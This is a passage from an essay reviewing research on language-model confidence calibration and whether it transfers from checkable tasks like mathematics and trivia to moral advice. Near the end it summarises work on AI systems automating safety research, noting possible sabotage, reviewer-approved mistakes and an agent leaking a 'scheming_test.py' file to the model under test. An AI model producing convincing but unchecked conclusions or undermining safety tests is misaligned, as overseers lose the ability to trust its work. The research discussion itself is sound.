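If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence earns 0.27 on average and stating 60% earns 0.36. Stating the true probability earns p² on average, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. That would not always hold with a logarithmic penalty, another common way to score forecasts. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average even at 50% confidence, so a model could do better by giving an obviously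 wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns 0.

The team trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples they removed one or both of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and mathematics. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five question sets from other subjects.

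For comparison, they trained separate estimators to predict when an ordinarily trained model was right. One was a linear probe, and another was a classifier made from a second full-sized language model.

| Estimate | Trained on | AUROC, same subject | AUROC, other sets | ECE, same subject | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Classifier | HotpotQA | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
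| Probe | HotpotQA | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| RLCR | Mathematics | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Classifier | Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Probe | Mathematics | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

After training on HotpotQA, RLCR's discrimination was almost the same on the other sets, but its calibration error was seven times as large. This result supports the transfer argument, which needs only discrimination. The support is weaker after training on mathematics, because AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60. The classifier was the best of the three estimates on mathematics but close to chance elsewhere, which shows that a good record on one subject can be misleading about others.

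Damani and colleagues also found a fault that anyone could look for without an answer key. When only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. RLCR's totals stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but went above it on other datasets. The same test would expose a judge that gave 80% to "she is obliged to go to the hospital" and 70% to "she is obliged to keep her promise", though it wouldn't show which number was too high.

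### From mathematics to science and trivia

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two models from Cohere on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each model estimates its chance of solving the problem before it starts thinking, then estimates the chance that its particular answer is right after giving it. The reward depends on how closely the first estimate matches the share of the model's attempts that succeed, and how closely the second matches whether that answer was correct.

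The table shows the second number before and after this training. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, TriviaQA has ordinary trivia, and SimpleQA has questions about facts so obscure that the models answered only about 5% correctly.

| Test set | ECE, 7 billion parameters | AUROC, 7 billion | ECE, 30 billion parameters | AUROC, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
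| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Calibration improved on every set, although both models had trained only on mathematics. On GPQA, however, the smaller model became no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, so a user could learn from its confidence that it is often wrong about science, but not which answers to doubt. It could still reduce its calibration error by lowering its confidence on every question, because it got fewer than 40% right and had been far too confident.

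The larger model's result on TriviaQA is the most impressive of the eight, with AUROC rising from 0.60 to 0.86. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model which trivia questions it answers correctly. That information must already have been in the model, and the training taught the model to report it. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to elicit a model's uncertainty about promises in the same way, provided that the model has such uncertainty and that it tracks the model's mistakes.

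Poor calibration carried over as well. When the team trained the larger model on the same problems but rewarded it only for right answers, its calibration error on GPQA rose from 0.248 to 0.400.

A developer who chooses between two versions of a model by their calibration on the training subject can end up with the one that is worse calibrated on other subjects. In one check, the team swapped the two targets, so that the early estimate had to predict whether the particular answer would be right and the late one the overall success rate. For the smaller model, the swapped version had a slightly lower calibration error on mathematics, the training subject (0.024 compared with 0.028), but a higher error on SimpleQA (0.529 compared with 0.296) and on the other two sets.

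### Using the base model's confidence

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before it is trained to follow instructions. Base models are often better calibrated than the finished versions. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this by averaging the probabilities that the base model assigns to the words in the finished model's answer. A version that needs less computation trains a linear map to approximate the base model's last internal state from the finished model's. Training the map requires questions but no right answers.

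The team trained the map on one of four sets of factual questions and tested it on the others. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the calibration error was on average within 0.001 of the error with a map trained on the test set's own questions. They compared this with temperature scaling, which, unlike the map, needs right answers. Its calibration error was 0.089 higher on average when they fitted it to one set and used it on another. The best adjustment depends on how often the model is right, which varies between sets.

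Although the map carried over from one question set to another, good calibration did not. Even with a map trained on each set's own questions, the Llama model's calibration error was 0.04 on TriviaQA and 0.31 on SQuAD, another of the four sets. Someone who tested BaseCal on TriviaQA and then relied on it for SQuAD would have been badly misled.

All four sets contain factual questions, and the paper does not test complex reasoning. BaseCal doesn't need known correct answers, so anyone could use it on judgments about poems, but the base model's probabilities might then reflect only what people tend to write about poems.

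### Probes that do worse than chance

The clearest failures come from probes. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about which people often hold false beliefs. The researchers gave each model right and wrong answers, and the probe had to use the model's activations to tell them apart. Across 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on questions they had not seen.

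For eight of these models, the team then tested TruthfulQA probes on school science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims to verify. The models' average AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had the lowest average, although its probe had scored 0.93 on TruthfulQA.

The TruthfulQA probe's scores on HaluEval, a set of true and invented answers, were all below chance, from 0.18 to 0.47. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the activations did contain an almost perfect signal of whether an answer was right.

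A linear probe is a direction in activation space, and it assigns more confidence to answers further along that direction. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost at right angles, which on its own would suggest scores near 0.5. A score of 0.18 suggests that the TruthfulQA probe also relied on some feature that goes with right answers in one dataset and wrong answers in the other.

This result is a real example of the pattern in World B, the imagined case in which a judge's confidence was calibrated on proofs and worse than chance on promises, except that here both sets of questions were factual. Premise 3 of the transfer argument also fails here, because the probe measured something different on HaluEval from what it measured on TruthfulQA. The researchers could discover this only because HaluEval has an answer key.

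These probes scored answers that the researchers supplied, and the results might differ for a model's own answers. However, the probes in Damani and colleagues' experiment scored a model's own answers, and they also performed close to chance outside their training subject.

### Trivia, sums and word problems

A probe can also predict success before the model has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the activations of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters at the last word of each question. Using trivia questions, they averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and questions it did not, and used the direction between the two averages as the probe.

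| Test set | Example of a question | AUROC, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (training set) | What are the four holy books of Hinduism called? | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Birth years | When was Thabo Mbeki born? | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Cities | In which country is Hungerford? | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| Olympic medals | Who won the men's team gymnastics in 1948? | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Simple sums | What is 5 plus 2? | 0.78 to 0.86 |
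| Word problems | How many clips did Natalia sell in two months? | 0.50 to 0.60 |

The probe worked about as well on simple sums as on trivia, so the boundary isn't between facts and mathematics. It may be between questions that a model answers from memory and questions that it has to work through, because a model that has to work out an answer can still make mistakes after reading the question. Consistent with this explanation, Kale (2027) found in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* that models judged their own success better after answering than before, and that the improvement was largest in mathematics.

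This can't be the whole explanation, because probes trained on word problems predicted success on word problems reasonably well. Some of the information was therefore present before the model began to answer, but the direction the probe learned from trivia didn't capture it. With any number of trivia questions, the score on word problems stayed near chance, and on the other factual sets about 2,600 questions worked as well as 48,000.

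The study also offers some support for transfer, because the model's internal signals carried over much better than the surface of the text. The team trained a rival predictor that used only the question's wording. For five of the six models it beat the probe on trivia, but on simple sums it scored between 0.34 and 0.53. Internal signals carried over most consistently in the largest model, and the larger of the two CALIBER models likewise improved more on science. None of these training experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may do even better.

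Advising the woman about the promise seems more like solving a word problem than recalling Thabo Mbeki's birthday, because the adviser has to weigh several considerations and can get any of them wrong. If so, good results on trivia are poor evidence about such advice, and results on long proofs should be better evidence.

### Easy and hard question sets

Some failures to transfer are less serious than they appear. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* trained probes to predict how often a model would succeed in 100 attempts at a question. It trained each probe on one of seven question sets and tested it on all seven. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a probe trained on school word problems had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.03 on new word problems and 0.04 on harder mathematics. On SimpleQA's obscure facts it scored 0.86, worse than the score of about 0.30 that random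 numbers would have received.

The model solved 96% of the word problems and 4% of the SimpleQA questions. A probe that predicted 96% for every question would score at least 0.84 on SimpleQA, so the very poor score there may show only that the probe predicted the usual success rate. The good score on word problems is no more informative, because the same constant prediction would score 0.041 at worst on those problems. Such a large difference in difficulty can hide everything else in a Brier score, so the probe might still have ranked the SimpleQA questions usefully.

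Training on a set with many successes and many failures helped in some cases. The same model got 65% of trivia questions right, and a probe trained on those questions had an error of 0.03 on word problems and 0.09 on SimpleQA. But with another model, Qwen3-8B, a trivia probe had an error of 0.24 on word problems, more than six times that of a probe trained on word problems, so training on trivia does not work for every model.

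The objection about difficulty applies less to Kale's experiments. They used three question sets for each of three subjects: factual recall, logic and mathematics. Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any set. The predictors read a model's state before it answered, and were trained to imitate probes that read its state afterwards. They carried over to a new set in the same subject, best in factual recall and least well in mathematics, but did substantially worse between subjects, for instance from factual recall to mathematics. Differences in difficulty therefore don't seem to account for the whole problem.

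Differences in difficulty would be a worse problem for value judgments. An engineer who moves a probe from word problems to SimpleQA can grade fifty answers and lower all the probe's estimates accordingly, but nobody can do this for judgments about promises, because there is no way to check which ones are correct.

### Training on several sets at once

These probes may have failed because they had seen only one kind of question. Cho and colleagues tested this by training probes on three combined question sets and testing them on another. For the five instruction-tuned models, the average AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91. Mistral's rose from 0.39 to 0.81. This is real transfer, because the new probes had seen no examples from the test set.

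Variety in the training data plausibly helps because a feature that goes with right answers in only one set is of little use to a probe that has to work on three. Training on all three favors features that go with right answers in each of them. On this view, the failures came from a poor choice of training data, which engineers know how to fix.

Three older GPT-2 models barely improved, though, scoring 0.50 to 0.56 after joint training. They were the smallest of the eight and the only ones without instruction training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and instruction training. The averages also leave out HaluEval, the set on which the original probes had done worst. And all the sets involve judging whether a short answer or claim is factually correct, so generalizing from three of them to a fourth is a small step.

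*On Calibration of Large Language Models* tested a larger change of subject. For each of three models, it trained a probe on trivia and word problems together, then tested it on two broad collections of exam questions. In three of the six pairings of model and collection, the combined probe did better than both the probe trained only on trivia and the one trained only on word problems, and in the other three it did worse than both.

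Even perfect joint training could remove only the features that mislead on some checkable subject. Suppose a probe responds to whether a competent grader would accept an answer. In trivia, algebra, chemistry and code, the accepted answer is also the right one, so training on those subjects would not discourage the probe from relying on acceptability. In the promise example, the acceptable answer and the right one might differ, and no subject with a reliable answer key can train the probe to distinguish them.

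### Why trained confidence carries further than a probe

RLCR and CALIBER carried over from one subject to another much better than most of the probes did. Comparing results across papers is risky because some probes read supplied answers, some read only the question, and others read finished answers. Damani and colleagues' comparison is fairer because all their estimators started from the same base model and learned from the same questions. RLCR still did better than the other estimators outside the training subject.

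Size doesn't explain the difference. The classifier was a full language model as large as the one it assessed, and after training on mathematics its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.55. Damani and colleagues suggest three other explanations:

- An RLCR model writes out an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, so it can notice a gap in this particular answer.
- The model keeps improving during training, so its confidence has to keep adapting and can't settle on a fixed set of cues.
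- The network that assesses the answer is the one that produced it, so it can use whatever it computed along the way.

They tested the first explanation by telling the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, which raised its calibration error on other sets from 0.21 to 0.26. An ordinarily trained model had an error of 0.46, which fell to 0.39 when it wrote such an analysis. Writing about uncertainty helps a little, but the reward accounts for most of the improvement. The other two explanations remain guesses.

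Part of the gain comes from a general drop in confidence. Ordinary training makes models overconfident on nearly everything, so a model that learns to state lower confidence in one subject will look better calibrated in every subject where it is often wrong. This would explain why the smaller CALIBER model's calibration improved on GPQA while its discrimination did not, but it can't explain the larger model's gains in discrimination on science and trivia.

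Lower confidence across the board would probably improve a judge of poems too, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which verdicts to trust. For a developer who wants to know whether a method might help with that, the change in its AUROC between subjects is much stronger evidence than a fall in calibration error.

### The same question about people

Psychologists use the term "metacognition" for people's ability to tell when they are wrong. They measure it by how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, adjusting for how good they are at the task. *Human Metacognition Across Domains* (Rouault et al., 2018) combined the results of earlier studies. People who were good at judging their own perception with one sense tended to be good at it with another, but the analysis found no correlation between perception and memory. Many of the studies were too small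 to detect a modest correlation. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (Mazancieux et al., 2020) tested 181 people on four different tasks and did find evidence of a shared ability.

Even if calibration is a general ability, training it in one subject might not improve it in others. *Training for Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested the effects of training on volunteers who made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. Such quick learning would make sense if people were mainly correcting their general level of confidence, as some of the language models seem to have done. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

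## What confidence measures far from its training data

A confidence estimate can still score fairly well on a new subject while measuring something different from what it measured before. If so, premise 3 of the transfer argument fails.

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight language models to predict their own accuracy, then worked out what those predictions tracked.

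### Accuracy and consistency

The models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, picking an option at once without writing out any reasoning. The team wanted questions that a model either knows or doesn't know, so that faulty reasoning wouldn't complicate the results. It read off the probability that the model gave to each option and computed two quantities:

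accuracy = p(correct option)

output consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of their probabilities, which is larger when the probabilities are more even. Consistency is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. It serves the same purpose as counting how many repeated runs agree. Only accuracy depends on which option is correct.

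Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but its consistency is 0.88 either way.

Each model then learned to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it. Training adjusted small sets of extra weights inside the model and a linear probe on its last layer. The team kept whole topics out of the training data for testing: in medicine, ophthalmology, physiology and skin; in the academic subjects, computer science, history and philosophy; and in arithmetic, multiplication by a one-digit number.

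Before training, the models stated their chance of being right, and on the held-out topics these estimates had an average correlation with accuracy of 0.04. After training, the estimates came from a probe instead, and the correlation was 0.73. Some of the gain may come from this change in method, but anyone looking only at these figures would conclude that the models had learned to recognize their own mistakes.

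### What the predictions followed

On the held-out medical topics, however, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The difference came from questions on which the model firmly chose a wrong option, where its accuracy was close to zero but its predictions were often high. Its predictions never fell below 25%, the accuracy of blind guessing, although the model did worse than that on many questions.

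On arithmetic the order was reversed. The predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, and they were low even for problems on which the model firmly chose a wrong answer. The other models mostly behaved the same way. On average, the correlation with consistency was 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy on the academic and medical sets, and 0.27 lower on arithmetic.

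The reason seems to be similarity to the training data rather than arithmetic itself. The held-out multiplications closely resembled problems in the training set, which included harder multiplications and additions with equally small numbers. None of the other medical topics resembles ophthalmology that closely. When the team tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and academic subjects, their predictions also followed consistency more closely. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the nearest training questions, the more the predictions followed consistency instead of accuracy.

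The order of learning fits this too. Early in training on the academic and medical sets, the predictions followed consistency on every question. Later they matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the held-out topics.

Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learn two separate things. They learn to report their consistency, meaning how concentrated their own answer probabilities are, and they can do this on any question. They also learn which kinds of question they tend to get wrong, but this helps only with similar questions, and an outside observer could learn it from a record of their answers. When the team moved the probe to the middle of the network in a further test, away from the output where the answer probabilities appear, it still tracked consistency, but the advantage of accuracy on arithmetic almost vanished.

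If a developer tested such an estimate only on arithmetic, it would catch even the mistakes the model makes consistently, but it would lose that ability on a distant subject, so premise 3 would fail. If the developer tested it on held-out medical topics, it would measure the model's consistency from the start and would probably continue to do so on other subjects. Premise 3 could then be true, but premise 4 would be doubtful, because a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

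Nearly all the models in the study had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might learn to track accuracy more widely. The held-out topics included philosophy, but only as multiple-choice questions with one recorded answer. The models also had no chance to reason, whereas an adviser on the promise would write out an argument and could then assess it. The RLCR and CALIBER models did assess finished answers, and the confidence of some carried over well, so the division between consistency and accuracy may be less sharp for models that do this.

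### What untrained models report

Most users interact with models that haven't had this training. Three studies from 2026 suggest that these models' stated confidence reflects several things besides the chance that an answer is right.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific code. They tested whether a model's answers reflected its own abilities on a particular question, beyond the question's difficulty for language models in general. On the general-knowledge questions, the models largely shared one scale of difficulty and differed mainly in the point on that scale at which they answered no. The scale had a correlation of 0.59 with the questions' actual difficulty for the models. On questions that divided the models,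 the correlation was only 0.23.

When one model predicted it could answer a question and another predicted it couldn't, the first was only slightly more likely to do better. This advantage disappeared between models of similar overall accuracy. Mathematics appeared to be an exception only because some models solved the problem before predicting whether they could. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgment of all the models was a better predictor of a given model's success than 20 repeated judgments by that model.

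This seems to conflict with the finding that models can learn to report their own consistency, which differs from model to model. But a model may contain information that it reports only after training. On three of the six benchmarks in Moran and Whiting's experiments, a simple classifier that counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in a model's reasoning about its confidence predicted success better than the model's yes-or-no answer did. Without that training, a model asked whether it can advise the woman may report only that questions about favors between friends usually look easy.

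A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answer to a factual question either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points. Calibration improved when the answer was presented as the user's, so this change in presentation is an easy way to reduce overconfidence.

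The researchers leave open whether the same thing happens on subjective questions, but this could be tested without knowing the right answers. One could show a system its own advice about the promise as if the woman had thought of it herself. If the system's confidence fell from 95% to 75%, then 20 points had come from seeing the advice as its own. Nobody could say whether 75% was right, but a user would know that the 95% depended partly on how the advice was presented.

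In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence. Later the models saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know." In four models tested without reasoning, stated confidence on a ten-level scale predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers predicted both about equally well, and predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with those probabilities, the remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. Four reasoning models showed a similar gap between predicting the decision and predicting correctness.

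Answer probabilities therefore look like the better signal on questions of fact. For a choice between "go" and "stay", though, they measure how firmly the model favors one verdict, which is another form of consistency.

### A verdict that never changes

Suppose the woman asks a model twenty times whether she should break her promise, and all twenty answers are that she should go to the hospital. The output consistency is 1, so a confidence estimate based on consistency will be high, whether the advice is sound or the model gives promises too little weight every time.

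Defenders of the transfer argument can reasonably reply that consistency is informative wherever a model is competent. On a subject it has learned well, a model's answers are consistent mainly because they are right, and they vary more on subjects it has learned less well. Yax and colleagues add that a model has no direct access to the truth, so an answer's agreement with what the model has learned may be the best internal estimate of whether the answer is correct. They cite evidence that people's confidence in what they perceive also follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

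The reply is correct, but it depends on how often the firm verdicts are right. Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts on promises. 80 are firm and 20 are wavering, and 10 of the wavering verdicts are right.

| Firm verdicts that are right | AUROC of consistency |
|---|---|
| 72 of 80 | 0.72 |
| 40 of 80 | 0.50 |
| 24 of 80 | 0.43 |

The model behaves the same way in all three rows. In the top row, consistency is a reason for the woman to trust firm advice more than wavering advice. In the middle row it is not, and in the bottom row she should trust the firm advice less.

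In medicine, researchers can find out which row they are in. Qwen3.5-9B gave the correct option an average probability of 57% on the held-out medical topics, where guessing would have given 25%, so it isn't surprising that its consistency was a fair guide. We have no such figure for judgments about promises. I think competence in medicine, law and mathematics is some evidence that a model will avoid mistakes in reasoning about ethics. But concluding that the model is probably competent in ethics assumes that competence carries over from checkable tasks to value judgments, which is the same assumption the transfer argument makes about confidence.

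Models are easiest to trust on easy moral questions. Hardly anyone would doubt a model that firmly advises against abandoning an injured stranger to keep a lunch appointment. Someone seeking advice doesn't need help with a case like that, and a model's success on such cases is little evidence that it can judge more evenly balanced ones.

### How steady are moral verdicts?

Researchers can at least measure whether models give the same moral verdict each time. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, for yes-or-no verdicts on 100 moral scenarios. Ten scenarios came in two wordings with the same meaning, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten. Over three identical runs, no model changed its verdict on more than 7 of the 100 scenarios, though three of the models ran at a setting meant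 to prevent random variation.

Yet the models disagreed with one another on 21 scenarios, including torture to stop a bomb and the editing of human embryos. The average agreement Madur reports implies that about 15 of these split four to one and 6 split three to two. If each question has one right answer, between 27 and 78 of the 105 verdicts on these scenarios are wrong. Even if all the changes between runs fell on these scenarios, at least 70 of the 105 verdicts were the same every time, so some steady verdicts were very likely wrong. The models agreed somewhat more on the disputed scenarios when they could reason first, but the sample is too small to be sure of the effect.

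How steady a model's verdict is depends on what changes in the prompt. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. The study altered the text or the instructions while keeping the underlying conflict the same, and counted how often the verdict changed.

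| Change | GPT-4.1 | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| None (disagreement among three runs) | 4% | 8% |
| Small irrelevant edits | 7% | 8% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 17% | 24% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 23% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 39% | 23% |
| Open-ended advice without set verdicts | 47% | 55% |

A language model had to sort the open-ended advice into verdicts, which may account for part of the figure in the last row. By the formula that Yax and colleagues use, GPT-4.1's average consistency over repeated runs was about 0.96, but moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts. Measuring consistency only by repeating the same question would have made its verdicts seem far more settled than they were. Four reasoning models were also sensitive to changes in the instructions.

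In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), two Claude models gave the same answers to identical prompts weeks apart at least 97% of the time, but changing the form of the question shifted their average stance at least 18 times as much as repeating it did. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports that a model can pass a paraphrase test while its moral stance still depends on whether the wording is positive or negative.

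Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also provide the best evidence here in favor of transfer. When a model's verdicts on a dilemma varied across repeated runs, changing the text was about twice as likely to change the verdict as when the model was nearly unanimous. If a dilemma has a single right answer and two versions describing the same facts get opposite verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong. Consistency across runs therefore seems to track one kind of moral error, the kind that depends on wording. However, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that changes of context, such as how close the people involved are to each other, also alter human judgments, so a model that responds to them may be picking up something that matters.

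De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) show in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that a model can become more consistent without its judgment improving. They trained a small Gemma model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, using the model itself to pick the better of each pair of arguments. On a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of the model's verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards.

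The model's judgment didn't improve on these measures. When everyday conflicts were told from each side, it sided with the narrator both times in 45% of cases before training and 44% after. Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Fables are a rough test of moral judgment, and this was one small model, but two variations of the training gave the same pattern. A developer who checked only whether verdicts stayed the same after reordering would have seen a clear improvement.

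De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a logic solver to confirm that every training dilemma was a real conflict, in which nobody could fulfill both duties at once. The solver could show that the woman can't be at the hospital and at her friend's house on the same morning. The researchers note that it couldn't settle whether preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise, so they left that to the model acting as judge.

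## How errors in value judgments differ from errors in mathematics and code

Suppose two judges each get 20 of 100 ethical verdicts wrong. One makes different slips each time it runs, such as misreading a word or losing track of a fact. The other gives too little weight to strangers' interests, so it gets the same 20 cases wrong every time. The judges are equally accurate, but repeating the questions would reveal only the first judge's mistakes.

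Premise 4 of the transfer argument is that the signal registers the kinds of error found in value judgments. Whether this is true therefore depends not just on how many errors occur, but also on which ones, how far different runs, models or raters make the same ones, and whether later events expose them.

Models make both random and consistent errors in every subject. They can be consistently wrong about arithmetic, and their answers to some moral dilemmas vary. The biggest difference is whether later events reveal the error. A faulty program fails a test or crashes, and developers can retrain the model on that failure even if every copy of the model made the same mistake. If a thousand people follow advice that undervalues strangers, a thousand strangers go without help, but those outcomes don't show how much the strangers' needs should have counted.

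### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the most detailed argument that errors are different where checking is hard. It starts from the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that Leike drew in a 2024 essay. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

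A fuzzy task, one that is hard to define precisely, can still be easy to supervise. It is hard to define what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognize buses easily, so they can supply reliable labels. The paper is about fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgment about them is systematically flawed. The labels for these tasks are wrong in a consistent direction, so collecting more of them doesn't correct the error.

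*Benchmarking real work*, a post about testing AI on software projects, points out that a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether someone has reached the goal. A 300-page proof written in ordinary prose has a clear goal but takes months to check. With the two funeral poems, the goal is unclear until someone decides whose taste matters, but after that a mourner can read both in two minutes and choose. The woman's promise has both problems. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. An engineer who shows that a judge's confidence holds up on very long proofs has tested it on tasks that are slow to check, but not on tasks with unclear goals.

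*benchmarking real work* also argues that benchmarks contain too few fuzzy tasks, because they are hard to grade, and so probably overstate what models can do on long projects. Records of confidence are affected by the same selection, since they include only mistakes that some grader could find.

### Mistakes that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues examine AI safety research, which companies hope to hand over to AI systems. Much of that work would be judging whether the next, more capable system is safe. Releasing the system to find out could be dangerous, so researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and decide how much it shows. The paper argues that AI systems doing this research could reach convincing but badly mistaken conclusions even if they weren't trying to sabotage it.

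Errors in value judgments can be harder to notice than errors in code, partly because developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of. Suppose a model starts with 100 mistakes in its code and 100 in its advice, and reviewers would notice half of each. Unit tests catch mistakes in code whether or not a reviewer would notice them, so training on test results might remove 90% of all the mistakes and leave 10, of which reviewers would miss 5. For the advice, the only labels come from reviewers, so training might remove 90% of the mistakes they notice and none of the others. That leaves 55 mistakes, of which reviewers would miss 50. The advice has 45% fewer mistakes than before, but reviewers would now miss 91% of those that remain, compared with 50% for the code.

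A probe trained on the reviewers' marks would learn to classify those 50 mistakes as correct. Output consistency doesn't depend directly on the marks, so it could still reveal the mistakes if the model's answers varied in those cases. But training that rewards an answer usually makes the model give it more often, so the mistakes that reviewers approve of may also become the model's most consistent answers.

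The paper gives several other reasons why AI mistakes might be harder to catch than human ones. AI systems make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For instance, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being examined. AI systems can also produce more work than people have time to review, and some of their arguments may be too strange for people to follow. Systems with the same weights and training data also tend to make the same mistakes.

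A shared mistake can make a conclusion wrong even when each study behind it is otherwise sound. Suppose ten studies find that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and its falsehood would make them all wrong, the chance is at least one in five. Likewise, ten judges that all tell the woman to go to the hospital may all be wrong because they share an assumption.

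Science has often recovered from shared mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues observe that this kind of correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to test. They cite a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman had documented errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein had studied how well experienced people decide under pressure, but they agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the subject has patterns regular enough to learn and the expert has had the chance to learn them from feedback. Without these conditions, experts can be wrong while feeling just as sure.

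During training, a model can get feedback many thousands of times on whether its code works. Someone who advises people about keeping promises, whether human or AI, mostly finds out whether they liked the advice, and can learn to be confident in whatever advice people like.

The argument applies better to ethics than to art. It assumes a right answer that reviewers consistently miss, as there is about whether an AI system is safe. Someone who thinks questions about promises also have such an answer has reason to worry about premise 4. But if the right poem for a funeral is the one that comforts the mourners, the mourners can hardly all be wrong, so their responses are good labels. Bowkis and colleagues count writing among the fuzzy tasks that people can supervise easily.

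### Could practice on checkable tasks be enough?

Some people in the field expect the problem to shrink as training broadens. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for the view that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will generalize to other subjects, including those that are hard to supervise.

This view has some support. Models already write well, although essays can't be tested the way code can. The CALIBER models were trained only on mathematics but became better calibrated on science and trivia. Much bad advice also comes from ordinary failures, such as forgetting a fact or contradicting oneself, and practice on long proofs should reduce those.

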